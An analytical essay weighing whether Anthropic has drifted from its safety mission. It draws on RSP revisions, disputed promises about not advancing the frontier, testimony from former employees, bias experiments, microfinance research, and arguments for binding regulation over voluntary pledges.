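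Soares thinks Anthropic fails this test, partly because its leaders do not speak plainly. In September, the journalist Anderson Cooper asked Amodei whether he earnestly believed AI could kill all humans. Soares says Amodei changed the subject to a researcher who had just resigned.

Soares argues that if Amodei regards the race as a misfortune, he should be working hard to end it, whatever Anthropic earns from it. This argument does not depend on a broken promise or a hidden motive. But "everything in their power" is an open-ended demand, and Karnofsky doubted that anyone would have listened to a company sounding the alarm in early 2026. Amodei had also published an essay on pacing AI development before Soares wrote. Within two weeks of the criticism, he had outlined legislation and announced the training delay. He has therefore begun to do some of what Soares asks, and the remaining disagreement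 is about whether it is enough.

A critic can also condemn the race without believing that Anthropic's goals have changed. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) infers from the company's conduct that it plans to race to the most capable AI it can control, then pause and spend its lead on alignment research before letting AI finish improving itself. CA23 considers this plan deeply flawed, partly because the lead would probably last less than a month. But if this is the plan, staying ahead is a deliberate gamble rather than mission drift.

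### Promises and the people who relied on them

A 2025 essay, written mainly for Anthropic employees, makes the most detailed case against the company. Its author argued that Anthropic could not be trusted unless its governance changed, because its leaders had given people reassuring impressions, including an alleged promise not to push the frontier, and then failed to live up to them when they became inconvenient.

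Some of the strongest evidence in the essay is a small edit to Anthropic's RSP. In the first version, Anthropic promised to manage its plans and finances so that it could afford to pause training if necessary. Later versions dropped this promise, and the author found no mention of the removal in the company's announcements or its log of changes. Anthropic still had a general commitment to pause at the time, so its later arguments about rivals and governments do not explain why it stopped promising to prepare for a pause. The promise may have been dropped by accident during redrafting. If the removal was deliberate, it is one of the few changes that may have saved money without any new evidence to justify it.

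The author also described severance agreements that barred departing employees from criticising Anthropic and from revealing the restriction. OpenAI's similar agreements became public in May 2024, but Anthropic did not publicly address its own until July, after an outsider drew attention to them. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, then replied that the practice conflicted with the company's mission, and that Anthropic was removing the terms and would not enforce them against anyone with safety concerns. He regretted that some agreements had been unclear about whether people could mention them. Neel Nanda, a former employee, said his had explicitly barred him from mentioning it.

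The essay's main criticism of Anthropic's governance was that outsiders could not tell how much power the Long-Term Benefit Trust had. Anthropic's agreement with its investors was not public, so outsiders could not confirm that the directors chosen by the trust could dismiss the chief executive.

The essay also covers Anthropic's response to SB 1047, a 2024 California safety bill. Anthropic opposed letting the state sue a developer for inadequate precautions before a catastrophe had happened or was imminent. By the author's count, the bill's sponsors fully met five of the company's requests and partly met three others, but Anthropic never formally supported the amended bill. A spokesperson said the company had wanted the bill to focus on frontier safety and avoid approaches too rigid for such a fast-moving technology.

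Some readers who accepted much of this evidence thought the author was trying to lower trust in Anthropic more than to understand it, and had not allowed for leaders who honestly change their minds. The author conceded that other AI companies behaved worse on SB 1047, but attributed Anthropic's better conduct entirely to its need to look good to its own staff. If good and bad conduct both count as signs of drift, an outsider can't learn much from either. But the explanation has one testable consequence. If the staff restrain the company, its conduct should get worse as they leave or stop objecting.

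The February rewrite gave critics a better-documented example of a broken promise. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz relays the account of Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion site LessWrong and says Anthropic employees told him on more than a dozen occasions that the RSP bound the company. Habryka says some told him they were ready to pause if they could not protect their models from state-backed hackers. In a public exchange, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, told a sceptic that the conditions for pausing were "very clear". Habryka argues that such assurances made it socially acceptable for employees to work at Anthropic, and says the senior people involved are now worth at least tens of millions of dollars.

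Yet Habryka also thinks the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it. He objects that the company should never have made the promise and should be held accountable for breaking it. Sam Bowman, an Anthropic researcher, replied that the company had misjudged the political environment, but that the new commitments still have some force because they involve third parties and more transparency that outsiders can verify. Mowshowitz doubted that Anthropic would ever stop for long, and promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if it made an extended and costly pause. Few critics have made such a clear commitment, and the delay that Amodei announced in November may require him to keep it.

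### What former employees say

Former OpenAI employees had earlier made similar criticisms of the company. Jan Leike, who had co-led its team for controlling superintelligent AI, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". His team had struggled to get computing power, although OpenAI had promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by mid-2023. Altman agreed that OpenAI had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it. The next month, 13 current and former employees of AI companies, most of them from OpenAI, warned in an open letter that these companies have strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight. OpenAI responded that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial.

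In April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees asked a court to let them support Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company's restructuring. They argued that taking control away from the nonprofit would violate the mission. OpenAI said the nonprofit would remain and its mission would not change. The following month, the company announced that the nonprofit would keep control.

Leike's charge is more informative than most because it concerns resources. A company can sincerely call safety its priority even as each product team makes a more urgent case for computing power. Whether a team received its promised share is a factual question that OpenAI could settle by publishing the figures.

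Jacob Coxon worked at OpenAI and Anthropic over three years and resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. According to Fortune (2026), he said that both companies care more about beating each other and their global competitors than about safety. An earlier Fortune report (2026) said he thought OpenAI's staff had not fully absorbed what was at stake for civilisation. He thought Anthropic's staff understood the risks well but were "locked in a race to get there first", believing that no rival would act as responsibly. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that he urged other researchers to consider using the moment to "call for different conditions".

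In the interview that Soares criticised, Amodei said that Coxon was not mainly concerned about Anthropic, which Coxon almost immediately disputed. Hubinger's reply was more candid. According to The Rundown AI's *Anthropic exit raises doubts about its safety message*, he considered today's models low risk and said that Anthropic was trying its best but was not clearly on track to solve alignment.

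Resignations are imperfect evidence because a company that had honestly changed its strategy would also lose people who disagreed with the change. The public also rarely hears from colleagues who looked at the same facts and stayed. But insiders can see how managers settle conflicts between safety and speed. Coxon describes people at Anthropic who kept their original fear and came to treat it as a reason to go faster, rather than people driven simply by greed.

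### How drift can happen without a lie

Several commentators think Anthropic's sincerity makes drift harder to resist. *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* (Thompson, 2026) argues that the company's belief in its own commitment to safety gives it licence to favour its business aggressively. White's *Activity tagged "Anthropic"* quotes a similar passage. According to that passage, Anthropic's safety justifications work because the company does not experience them as justifications. It believes that it alone is worried enough about superintelligence, and this belief excuses one decision after another. People who are sure of their motives have less cause to check their reasoning than people who suspect themselves of greed.

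Employees who own shares in their company have a financial reason to accept convenient arguments. At a valuation of $1.5 trillion, an employee who owned one ten-thousandth of Anthropic would have shares worth $150 million, and a long pause that cut the company's value by 10% would cost them $15 million. In *Anthropic are the Good Guys* (2026), Ivan Vendrov, a former employee, recalls a "fear-greed complex" that paralysed him at the company three years earlier. Shares can also discourage people from speaking. In its old exit agreements, OpenAI threatened departing employees with the loss of shares they had already earned if they refused to sign or later criticised the company. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left in 2024, refused to sign even though he expected this to cost him most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later dropped the terms, and Altman said it had never taken back anyone's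 shares.

Investors can influence a company by attaching explicit conditions to their money, as OpenAI's did in 2024, but the prospect of further funding can also give them influence. When Anthropic was considering money from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar in 2025, Amodei acknowledged that an investor's implied promise to join future funding rounds could give the investor "some soft power". He proposed to take as much money as he could get without conditions and to hold firm if investors later made demands. This would stop an investor from dictating a decision, but managers could still avoid decisions that might deter the next investor.

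Hiring and departures can change an organisation even if nobody in it changes their mind. Suppose a company has 100 employees, and 50 of them are uneasy about its pace. Twenty of those 50 leave, and the company hires 120 people, of whom 30 are uneasy. It now has 200 employees, 60 of them uneasy, so the uneasy share has fallen from 50% to 30%. Turnover can also raise that share. Leike, for example, moved to Anthropic after leaving OpenAI, and a reputation for safety presumably attracts other recruits like him. To find out which effect is stronger, an outsider would need to know what staff believe and how those who leave differ from those who join.

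### Experiments on judging one's own case

People also interpret evidence in their own favour, even when they have reason to be accurate. The economists Linda Babcock and George Loewenstein and their colleagues demonstrated this in the 1990s with bargaining experiments based on a real Texas lawsuit, in which a motorcyclist sued a driver for $100,000 after a collision. The researchers randomly assigned participants to represent the plaintiff or the defendant and gave both sides the same case file. Before negotiating, each participant privately estimated the judge's award, with a bonus for accuracy, and stated what they considered a fair settlement. Each pair then tried to agree on a payment. If they failed, the judge's award applied and both sides paid legal costs.

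In the 1993 study *Self-Serving Assessments of Fairness and Pretrial Bargaining*, people were randomly assigned to play the plaintiff or the defendant and given the same case file. Plaintiffs predicted awards that were on average about $14,500 higher than defendants predicted, and their idea of a fair settlement was about $17,700 higher. Pairs whose predictions were further apart were less likely to settle.

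In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues then varied when people learned their role. Some learned it before reading the file, and others learned it after reading the file but before making their estimates and negotiating.

| | Role known before reading | Role learned after reading |
|---|---|---|
| Average gap between the two sides' predictions of the award | About $18,600 | About $6,900 |
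| Pairs that failed to settle | 28% | 6% |

Both groups had the same stake in the outcome when they gave their estimates, so the difference suggests that much of the bias arises while people are reading, as they decide which facts matter and which arguments are strong. The bias need not involve any intention to mislead, since participants had a reason to predict the judge correctly.

Managers at an AI company always know their role before they see the evidence, and their company would gain from one reading of each new test result or report about a rival. The evidence is often ambiguous, as in the biology tests that Anthropic could not interpret, which leaves plenty of room for bias. The stakes are also far larger than a few dollars, which could make managers more partial but could also make them more careful.

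The experiments measured the distance between two opposing sides, not how far each was from the truth, so they cannot show how biased any particular company is. Critics also have roles that could bias them. A campaigner who has warned about AI companies for years has a reason to read an ambiguous policy change as a betrayal, and some people who signed the CAIS statement run or invest in competing technology businesses.

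In *Creating Convergence* (1997), Babcock, Loewenstein and Samuel Issacharoff also found a partial remedy. When they asked some participants to list the weaknesses in their own case before negotiating, the share of pairs that failed to settle fell from 35% to 4%. A company could similarly have staff write down the best argument against proceeding before its leaders decide, and outsiders could check whether it had. Requiring the company to explain why it is going ahead, as Anthropic's Risk Reports do, is a weaker safeguard because people can usually find reasons for what they already want.

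### What happened in microfinance

Researchers have studied mission drift most systematically in microfinance, where organisations make small loans to poor people whom ordinary banks neglect. Many of these lenders began as charities and later sought profits or private investors. Observers feared they would move towards better-off customers, because a large loan earns more interest than a small one and costs little more to administer.

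Mersland and Strøm (2010), in *Microfinance Mission Drift?*, tested this with data on several hundred lenders over 11 years. They mainly measured average loan size, assuming that poorer people borrow less. They also checked whether lenders were shifting from groups to individuals, from rural to urban areas, and away from women. Across the industry, they found no increase in average loan size and no general move towards individual or urban lending. They did find evidence of commercial pressure, since lenders with higher average profits tended to make larger loans. But lenders with higher costs did too, and Mersland and Strøm concluded that a lender could protect its mission by becoming more efficient.

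*Financial Performance and Outreach* (Cull, Demirgüç-Kunt and Morduch, 2007) examined 124 lenders in 49 countries and found that serving the poor could be profitable, but that there was a trade-off between profitability and reaching the very poorest.

Even a clear rise in loan size would not have proved mission drift. Armendáriz and Szafarz (2011), in *On Mission Drift in Microfinance Institutions*, point out that the loans of a lender that keeps to its mission may grow because its customers repay and qualify for more. A lender may also take on richer customers so that their interest pays for loans to poorer ones. Anthropic makes a similar argument for its commercial business, saying that revenue pays for safety research. In both cases, an outsider has to trace how the money is spent to see whether the profitable work supports the rest.

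The microfinance research gives reason not to treat commercial pressure as proof of mission drift. Hundreds of lenders needed income and many wanted profits, yet the typical lender did not abandon its customers in the way people had feared. It also points to costs as well as greed as a source of pressure. A frontier lab that must pay for enormous amounts of computing power may be pushed towards whatever sells, even if its founders have no interest in becoming rich.

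But an average across hundreds of lenders can hide a few that drifted badly, and there are only a handful of frontier AI companies, any one of which could do serious harm. Microfinance researchers could also count the loans and see who received them. AI companies' missions are harder to measure, because much of what they promise is that certain disasters will not happen. A lab could drift for years and keep an excellent safety record until a model became dangerous enough for the drift to matter.

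## The case that motives cannot be known and only binding rules matter

Since drift may stay invisible until it does harm, some observers take a third view, that outsiders should stop trying to detect it. They argue that nobody outside a company can know its motives well enough to rely on them. They also argue that a pledge doesn't constrain a company that can rewrite it, however sincere the company is, so only promises that somebody else enforces matter.

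Karpf (2026) made this kind of argument in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a response to Amodei's call in September for slower AI development. Karpf granted for the sake of argument that Amodei's concern was genuine. But he pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race Amodei wanted to slow, and he did not think the industry should police itself. In his view, technologies develop in whatever direction is profitable, and regulation helps determine what is profitable.

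### Whether a revisable policy is a commitment

Anthropic describes its RSP as a voluntary framework. When Karnofsky published his defence of version 3.0, readers argued in the comments about whether such a policy had ever been a commitment. Hubinger stood by his earlier statement that the conditions for pausing were very clear. He argued that the old text spelled them out, and that whether Anthropic might later change the text was a separate matter. Critics answered that Anthropic's leaders would change the policy if they no longer thought a pause wise when the time came, and that the text left out this deciding condition. One critic thought an honest version would have been described as an internal document that the company was publishing for transparency and intended to follow for now.

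Karnofsky and Hubinger both replied that the policy was mainly meant to lead to regulation. Hubinger now considers that extremely unlikely, which is why version 3.0 relies on transparency instead. Karnofsky added that his earlier writing had discussed escape clauses. Another reader found a promise in it to delay development "if needed", with no mention of what other companies did. Habryka accepted that Karnofsky had been consistent, but said Anthropic's employees had never told him the policy depended on rivals adopting similar ones.

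Anyone who offers this defence concedes much of the critics' point. If governments were supposed to make the policy binding, then until they acted it was a proposal backed by a company's good intentions.

But Karnofsky, in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), rejects the idea that Anthropic can change the policy at any time. He began pushing for the rewrite in February 2025, and getting it took a year of hard work. He wants future revisions to meet some resistance, though less than this one did. Commitments can therefore bind to different degrees, and they bind more when changing them is slow and embarrassing. Here the resistance delayed the change but did not prevent it.

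Few people in the dispute wanted Anthropic to keep its word whatever the consequences. Mowshowitz noted that even supporters of a pause were not asking for a senseless one just because the company had promised it. But like Habryka, he still wanted to hold Anthropic accountable for having made the promise.

### Why a sincere company would break its promise

Economists call this problem time inconsistency. A plan is best when it is announced, but no longer best when the time comes to carry it out. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott set out the argument in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). In one of their examples, a government does not want people to build houses on a flood plain, so it announces that it will never pay for dams and levees there. If people build anyway, protecting them becomes the best policy, and people who foresee this will build. The announcement fails even though the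 government has learned nothing surprising and its goals are the same.

A similar example, with invented numbers, shows how this could happen to an AI company that cares only about preventing catastrophe. The units measure safety as the company judges it. A pledge to pause adds 4 units if others believe it, because rivals copy it and legislators borrow from it. Later, a model crosses a threshold before the safeguards are ready. Pausing would reduce safety by 3, because less careful developers would take the lead. Continuing would reduce it by 1 because of the danger from the company's own model and, if people had believed the pledge, by another 1 because breaking it would lose their trust.

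| | Gain from the pledge | Cost at the threshold | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Others believe the pledge and the company pauses | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Others believe the pledge and the company continues | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Nobody believes the pledge and the company continues | 0 | 1 | −1 |

By the time the model crosses the threshold, the company has already benefited from its pledge. Stopping would now mean a loss of 3 and continuing a loss of 2, so it continues. It made the pledge sincerely and breaks it in pursuit of the same goal. But rivals and legislators can work this out in advance. If they do, they ignore the pledge, and the company ends up with −1, the same as if it had promised nothing. A company that could not break its pledge would have ended up with 1.

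The usual remedy is precommitment, which means accepting a restriction now to limit one's later choices. According to Semafor, an Anthropic board member compared the old approach to being tied to the mast, as Odysseus was when his ship passed the Sirens. Odysseus's crew had orders to tighten the ropes if he begged them to let him go, but Anthropic could remove its own restrictions.

A law could change this example in two ways. With a penalty of 2, the company would lose 4 by continuing instead of 2. That is more than the 3 it would lose by pausing, so it would pause. If the law also made its rivals pause, pausing would no longer hand them the lead. The company's loss from pausing might then fall from 3 to 1, and it would pause even without a penalty. Anthropic makes much the same argument when it says some safeguards only make sense if other companies match them.

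A company that had drifted, and cared mainly about its market share, would break the pledge because it would lose sales by pausing, though it would lose some goodwill by breaking its word. A company that had updated, perhaps because it had learned that its rivals were closer than it thought, would also break the pledge. The likelihood ratio is therefore close to 1, and an outsider can learn almost nothing about the motive from the broken promise. Karnofsky expected a company with little interest in reducing risk to abandon its commitment once it became constraining. The example suggests that a company with a strong interest in reducing risk might do the same.

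The result depends on the numbers, however. If the company put the harm from continuing at 6 because its model was very dangerous, it would pause, while a company that cared only about market share might not. Conduct is therefore more informative about motives when the danger is severe. Reputation can also partly substitute for a law. A company that expects to need people's trust for many years loses more by breaking its word, but one that expects the decisive period to be short may not care much about its reputation afterwards.

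Karnofsky wanted to revise the promise before it came due. Anthropic could have waited and used its escape clause, and he does not think this would obviously have been wrong. But he feared that other developers would conclude they could scrap such commitments as soon as they became inconvenient. Giving notice is fairer to people who rely on a promise, but it also means that nobody will find out whether Anthropic would have kept this one.

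### Tegmark's case for turning pledges into law

Max Tegmark, chair of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, makes a political version of this argument. He told Axios that all the AI labs "succumb to the incentives", and that Anthropic was only the most striking case because it had talked most about safety. He thinks the race might not have escalated if the companies had pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law, but he says they spent years stalling meaningful regulation instead.

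One company's restraint may achieve little, as in a case Axios described. Anthropic would not let the military use Claude for domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. The Defense Department reduced its use of Claude in response, and within hours OpenAI had agreed to supply models for the department's classified networks. OpenAI said it shared many of Anthropic's safety concerns, but critics thought its agreement allowed broad military use.

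Tegmark's institute has since published further evidence of a common pattern. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported in July that reviewers for the institute's AI Safety Index found Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause at specified danger thresholds, which the reviewers called "moving the goalposts". Anthropic still ranked first, with a C+.

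These companies have different owners, founders and sources of money, so the pattern is hard to blame on the character of a few executives. But the four cases are not independent, because the companies watch one another and some of their policies explicitly allow for what rivals do. They also faced the same ambiguous tests and the same lack of government action, so they could have learned the same lessons or yielded to the same temptation. Tegmark's remedy applies either way, since a law would hold a company to its pledge.

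He thinks concern about children's safety could help get such laws passed. Evidence that chatbots can harm children has alarmed politicians on both the left and the right. He thinks a law requiring companies to check before release that their models do not push people towards self-harm could lead to broader testing requirements.

A pledge is not binding just because a government is involved. In *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (October 2026), Wheeler objected that President Trump's accord with AI companies let them define the scope and scale of their own oversight. If the companies can decide what such a pledge requires, it has the same weakness as the old RSP.

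### Sacks's reply that companies are free to slow down

David Sacks, the White House's AI and crypto czar until March 2026 and now chair of the president's council of science advisers, draws the opposite conclusion. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he told the two companies to slow down and stop asking for anything in return. He argued that they are the frontier, so the easiest way to avoid building superintelligence is for them to agree not to build it. He rejected both a government approval process and an antitrust exemption, which he said would let them "form a cartel". He thinks product liability and market pressure already discipline them.

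Sacks is right that no law forces a company to build at full speed. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, observed that the leading AI startups could in theory slow down at any time, although competition and planned share sales stood in the way. Anthropic's delay in November confirmed that a company can slow down. Amodei has proposed a legal "speed limit" on AI that builds better AI, and Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0*, notes that a 14-day version is already running inside Anthropic. Because no law requires that limit, Anthropic can also lift it.

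In the payoff example, a company that slows down alone loses out, but slowing down together raises legal problems. Yildirim (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount*, reported that the three companies had been working together on safety for several weeks, and that Amodei wanted the US government to "mediate or at least enable" such cooperation. Within a week, a lawsuit was claiming that these three companies and SpaceXAI had coordinated to slow AI development, potentially harming paid subscribers (Scripps News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). The lawsuit's existence doesn't show that the claim is sound, but companies that took up Sacks's suggestion and agreed not to build something would have to reckon with similar claims.

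Product liability could provide the penalty needed in the example, but courts award damages only after someone has suffered harm. A company also cannot pay more than it owns, so the threat of damages deters it no more from a disaster that would bankrupt it ten times over than from one that would bankrupt it once. Liability is better suited to ordinary accidents than to the catastrophes that safety frameworks cover.

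Sacks does make claims about motives. In October 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) quoted his charge that Anthropic was pursuing "regulatory capture", meaning it wanted to shape regulation to its own advantage. After Coxon resigned from Anthropic, Sacks suggested that the resignation was "orchestrated" (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*). He also told CBS News that fear of AI was "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, 2026). He and Tegmark both distrust what the companies say about themselves, so much of their disagreement over rules is about how dangerous they think the technology is.

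### Where rules still depend on character

The case for binding rules explains why the text of a pledge is weak evidence of what a company will do. It does not show that outsiders can ignore character, partly because the companies help write the rules. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) observed in July that the people with the most money and computing power were lobbying hardest for regulation. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts that a complex certification process would require, while startups would struggle. When Amodei proposed in June that governments should be able to block dangerous AI, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted accusations that Anthropic wanted to lock in its dominance.

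Amodei said in Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) that whether regulation favours big companies depends on its content, and that Anthropic tries hard to propose rules that slow down frontier companies and help smaller ones. Legislators can check part of this without knowing his motives, by working out who would bear the costs of a proposal. They have more trouble checking a company's claim that a safeguard is impossible or a test is unreliable, because the company has most of the relevant information. They then have to decide how far to trust the company.

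A law can also leave the important decisions with the company. One of Karnofsky's critics pointed out that California and New York require developers to have safety frameworks and follow them, which binds a company less if it can loosen its own framework.

Karnofsky doubts that anyone can yet write a policy that would improve a company's conduct even if nobody there cared about safety. He thinks people understand risk assessment too poorly to write such detailed rules, and that these policies work mostly because some employees take them seriously. Nick Reese, a former Homeland Security official whom Huamani and Chan interviewed, suggested judging AI companies the way people judge airlines, by whether they avoid crashes. Aviation regulators do not need to know whether an airline's executives care about safety, but they have decades of accidents to learn from, while regulators of frontier AI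 have to act before the worst accidents happen.

Even good rules would come too late for some decisions. A researcher choosing between job offers this year has to guess how each company will behave when its safety and sales staff disagree. An investor has to guess whether managers will disclose a problem that no law yet requires them to report.

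## What was promised about building frontier models

Anyone making such a guess will want to know whether a company has kept its promises so far, but people disagree about what some of those promises were. The longest-running dispute is over whether Anthropic promised not to advance the frontier of AI capabilities. If it did, it has broken that promise with each record-setting Claude model. If it only planned to stay behind the frontier for a while, the same models reflect a change of strategy, which may have been a good one.

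The evidence varies in quality. A published text has a date, and anyone can check its wording. First-hand testimony comes from people who took part in a conversation, though they may misremember it or have heard what they hoped to hear. Hearsay comes from people who know of the conversation only through others.

### What Anthropic published

A founding announcement in 2021 invited applicants who wanted to combine safety research with "scaling", making models larger and training them with more computing power. It set no limit on scaling. The 2025 essay addressed to Anthropic's employees also quotes an early description of the company's approach. The speaker thought Anthropic should not be "racing ahead" or building models far bigger than those of other organisations, and should do its safety work on models "reasonably close to state of the art". This is the nearest thing to a public statement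 of restraint from those years, but it was the speaker's opinion of what the company should do.

The fullest early statement on building frontier models is Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety*, published on 8 March 2023, the month Claude went on sale. Anthropic wrote that a major reason for its existence was the need for safety research on frontier systems. It argued that some serious dangers might arise only in systems close to human ability, and that some safety methods work only on large models. One such method is Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles. Anthropic said it must "make every effort" to prevent safety-motivated research from speeding up the deployment of dangerous technology, but it also did not want excessive caution to confine careful researchers to systems far behind the frontier.

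The most specific passage describes a past decision. Anthropic had trained the first Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. It began to offer Claude to the public once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. Anthropic also stated a general aim to be "thoughtful about demonstrations of frontier capabilities". It did not promise to decide the same way again, although a reader could reasonably infer a policy of never releasing a model well ahead of everyone else's.

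Anthropic was firmer about what it would do if AI proved very hard to make safe. It would collect evidence of this and "sound the alarm", or in a slightly less bleak case might support a halt to AI progress while safety research caught up. It would always assume such a scenario was possible until it had sufficient evidence otherwise. According to the 2025 essay, Amodei said in July 2025 that he saw "absolutely no evidence" that the company would have no way to control the technology. That reverses the burden of proof Anthropic set in 2023, because he cited a lack of evidence of danger rather than evidence of safety. In November 2026, Amodei wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely, again without describing what would persuade it. His public call in September 2026 for slower development does look much like the promised alarm.

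### What investors and employees remember

The stronger version of the promise comes from private conversations with Amodei. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic, reportedly believed the company had an explicit policy of not advancing the frontier. His statement is no longer online where he made it, so this account relies on people who saw it.

The pseudonymous writer Gwern recalls discussing Anthropic's plans with Amodei at some length in late October 2022. Gwern understood that Anthropic would build models at or beyond the frontier for safety research but offer the public only second-best ones. It would wait for another company to raise the standard before catching up, so that it could stay relevant without accelerating the race. This account is first-hand and unusually detailed, but Gwern wrote it down only after Moskovitz's view had become widely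 known, so it is weaker corroboration than an earlier account would have been.

According to the 2025 essay, Nishad Singh, a former executive of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, came away with the same impression, and Anthropic's leaders gave the assurance to many others, including prospective employees. Both claims rest only on the author's word.

Anthropic's employees have given a different account, which also comes mostly through critics. One person who raised Moskovitz's belief with several employees at a social event reports that some described holding back as "our de facto strategic priorities at the time" and denied that it was ever an explicit commitment. The employees who assured Habryka that the RSP was binding contrasted it with any vaguer promises about capabilities.

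The accounts differ on whether the restraint covered training or only release, and on whether it was a promise or a plan. People often confuse these two questions.

| Evidence | Grade | Training | Release | Promise or plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early description of the approach | Quoted statement | Close to other labs, not far ahead | Avoid hype | Opinion |
| Anthropic's essay of March 2023 | Published text | Near the frontier | Be "thoughtful" | Aim, with one past example |
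| Gwern's recollection | First-hand testimony | At or beyond the frontier | Second-best models only | Policy |
| Moskovitz's belief | First-hand in origin, now second-hand | Unclear | No advance on the frontier | Explicit policy |
| Singh's impression | Hearsay | Unclear | No advance on the frontier | Commitment |
| Employees at the social event | Hearsay | Unclear | Hold back for a time | Plan |

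These accounts may all be honest. An executive who describes a current plan with enthusiasm can easily lead an investor to think it is a promise. The person who had questioned the employees listed other possibilities, including a real change of mind, deliberate vagueness, a lie and self-deception. That person also argued that even careless wording was a serious fault in someone raising huge sums to build a dangerous technology. Whichever explanation is right, people who relied on private assurances from Anthropic's leaders formed expectations that the company later did not meet, so such assurances deserve less weight in future.

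### From second best to the front

Anthropic's first releases were consistent with Gwern's account. Gwern considered Claude 2 substantially weaker than OpenAI's GPT-4, although it could process longer texts. Outsiders came to see Anthropic as restrained. Gwern recalls that Altman's attempt to remove Helen Toner from OpenAI's board began with a paper she had co-written, which mentioned in passing that Anthropic was not pushing the frontier the way OpenAI was.

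Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus in March 2024 and, according to the 2025 essay, described the model as advancing the frontier. In May 2025, it called Claude Opus 4 the world's best coding model. Michael Gerstenhaber, an Anthropic product lead, told Fortune (2025) that the company saw this as a race to the top and was "putting pressure on all the labs" to improve AI safely.

Anthropic's release practice had therefore changed within a year of the 2023 essay, whichever account of the private conversations is right. The 2025 essay criticises the company for never clearly acknowledging a change of policy. Amodei does not accept that the underlying strategy changed. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) quotes his post of 21 October, where he wrote that the strategy "has always been what I've called the 'race to the top'", and reports his view that it works only if the company is at the frontier.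 That view does not contradict what Gwern remembers, because a company with the second-best model is still at the frontier in the ordinary sense, but it gives no reason for moving from second place to first.

### Two arguments that permit different speeds

Anthropic has given two main reasons for building frontier models. One is that safety research requires models advanced enough to show the dangers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that slowing down to study the alignment of 2023's models would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, whereas current models offer a wealth of insight. This is a good reason not to fall years behind but a weak reason to be first, since a lab a few months behind the leader could still study most of the same problems.

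The other argument, the race to the top, does favour being first, because a leader has more influence. Amodei says that when a recruit chooses Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few recruits have done so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. Rivals can also adopt safety techniques that Anthropic publishes, and its risk analyses can help the public and legislators oversee the industry.

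Critics object that this argument can justify any speed. If a bigger lead always brings more influence, a careful company always has a reason to go faster, and so does every rival that considers itself careful. Amodei denies that the race to the top means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI, and he admits that being ahead speeds up the field. But he gives no way to tell when the harm exceeds the benefit. Suppose a company extends its lead by a month, and a rival responds by adopting one more safeguard but also releasing its next model two months sooner. The extra month reduces risk overall only if the safeguard lowers the risk by more than the earlier release raises it, and Amodei estimates neither effect.

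In notes on *Anthropic - Core Views on AI Safety*, Matuschak made a related objection to the 2023 essay. He argued that Anthropic's founders, funders and employees would all face enormous incentives to accelerate, and he found no discussion of how they would resist them. He also found no explanation of why other labs would pay attention to Anthropic's safety work. Anthropic has since given one, and much of its case for leading now depends on its influence over other labs.

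Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, rejects the choice between leading and falling behind. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), he argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. The US lead over China is far shorter than that, so he thinks an international agreement is probably necessary. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible to allow time for negotiations. If he is right about the number of years, whether a company helps bring about an agreement matters much more than its position in the race.

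### What would count against the race to the top

If the influence argument is right, rivals should adopt safety practices after Anthropic does, and sooner than they otherwise would. Outsiders can check this. Much of the early record fits, since rivals introduced similar frameworks soon after the first RSP. The later record is worse, since the AI Safety Index found that Anthropic and its main rivals had all weakened or dropped their pause commitments. If companies copy a leader's safeguards, they may also copy its decisions to weaken them, so an assessment of Anthropic's influence has to include both.

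The argument also predicts that Anthropic's influence will grow as its models improve. But Anthropic published its best-known success, the RSP, in September 2023, when in Gwern's judgement its best public model was well behind GPT-4. The RSP started the practice most widely copied across the industry. Political interest in AI risk was unusually high that autumn, which may explain why others followed. Amodei also allows that the race to the top works to some extent for a company whose models are behind. Still, the case suggests that a company can set an example without having the strongest model.

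Embedded evaluators will be a better test of the influence argument. In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's, so they could check its safety practices and report incidents. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, reported that Altman also supported the idea. The influence argument gains support if the other leading companies admit evaluators on similar terms without a law requiring it, and loses support if they endorse the idea but keep evaluators out or admit them only after legislation.

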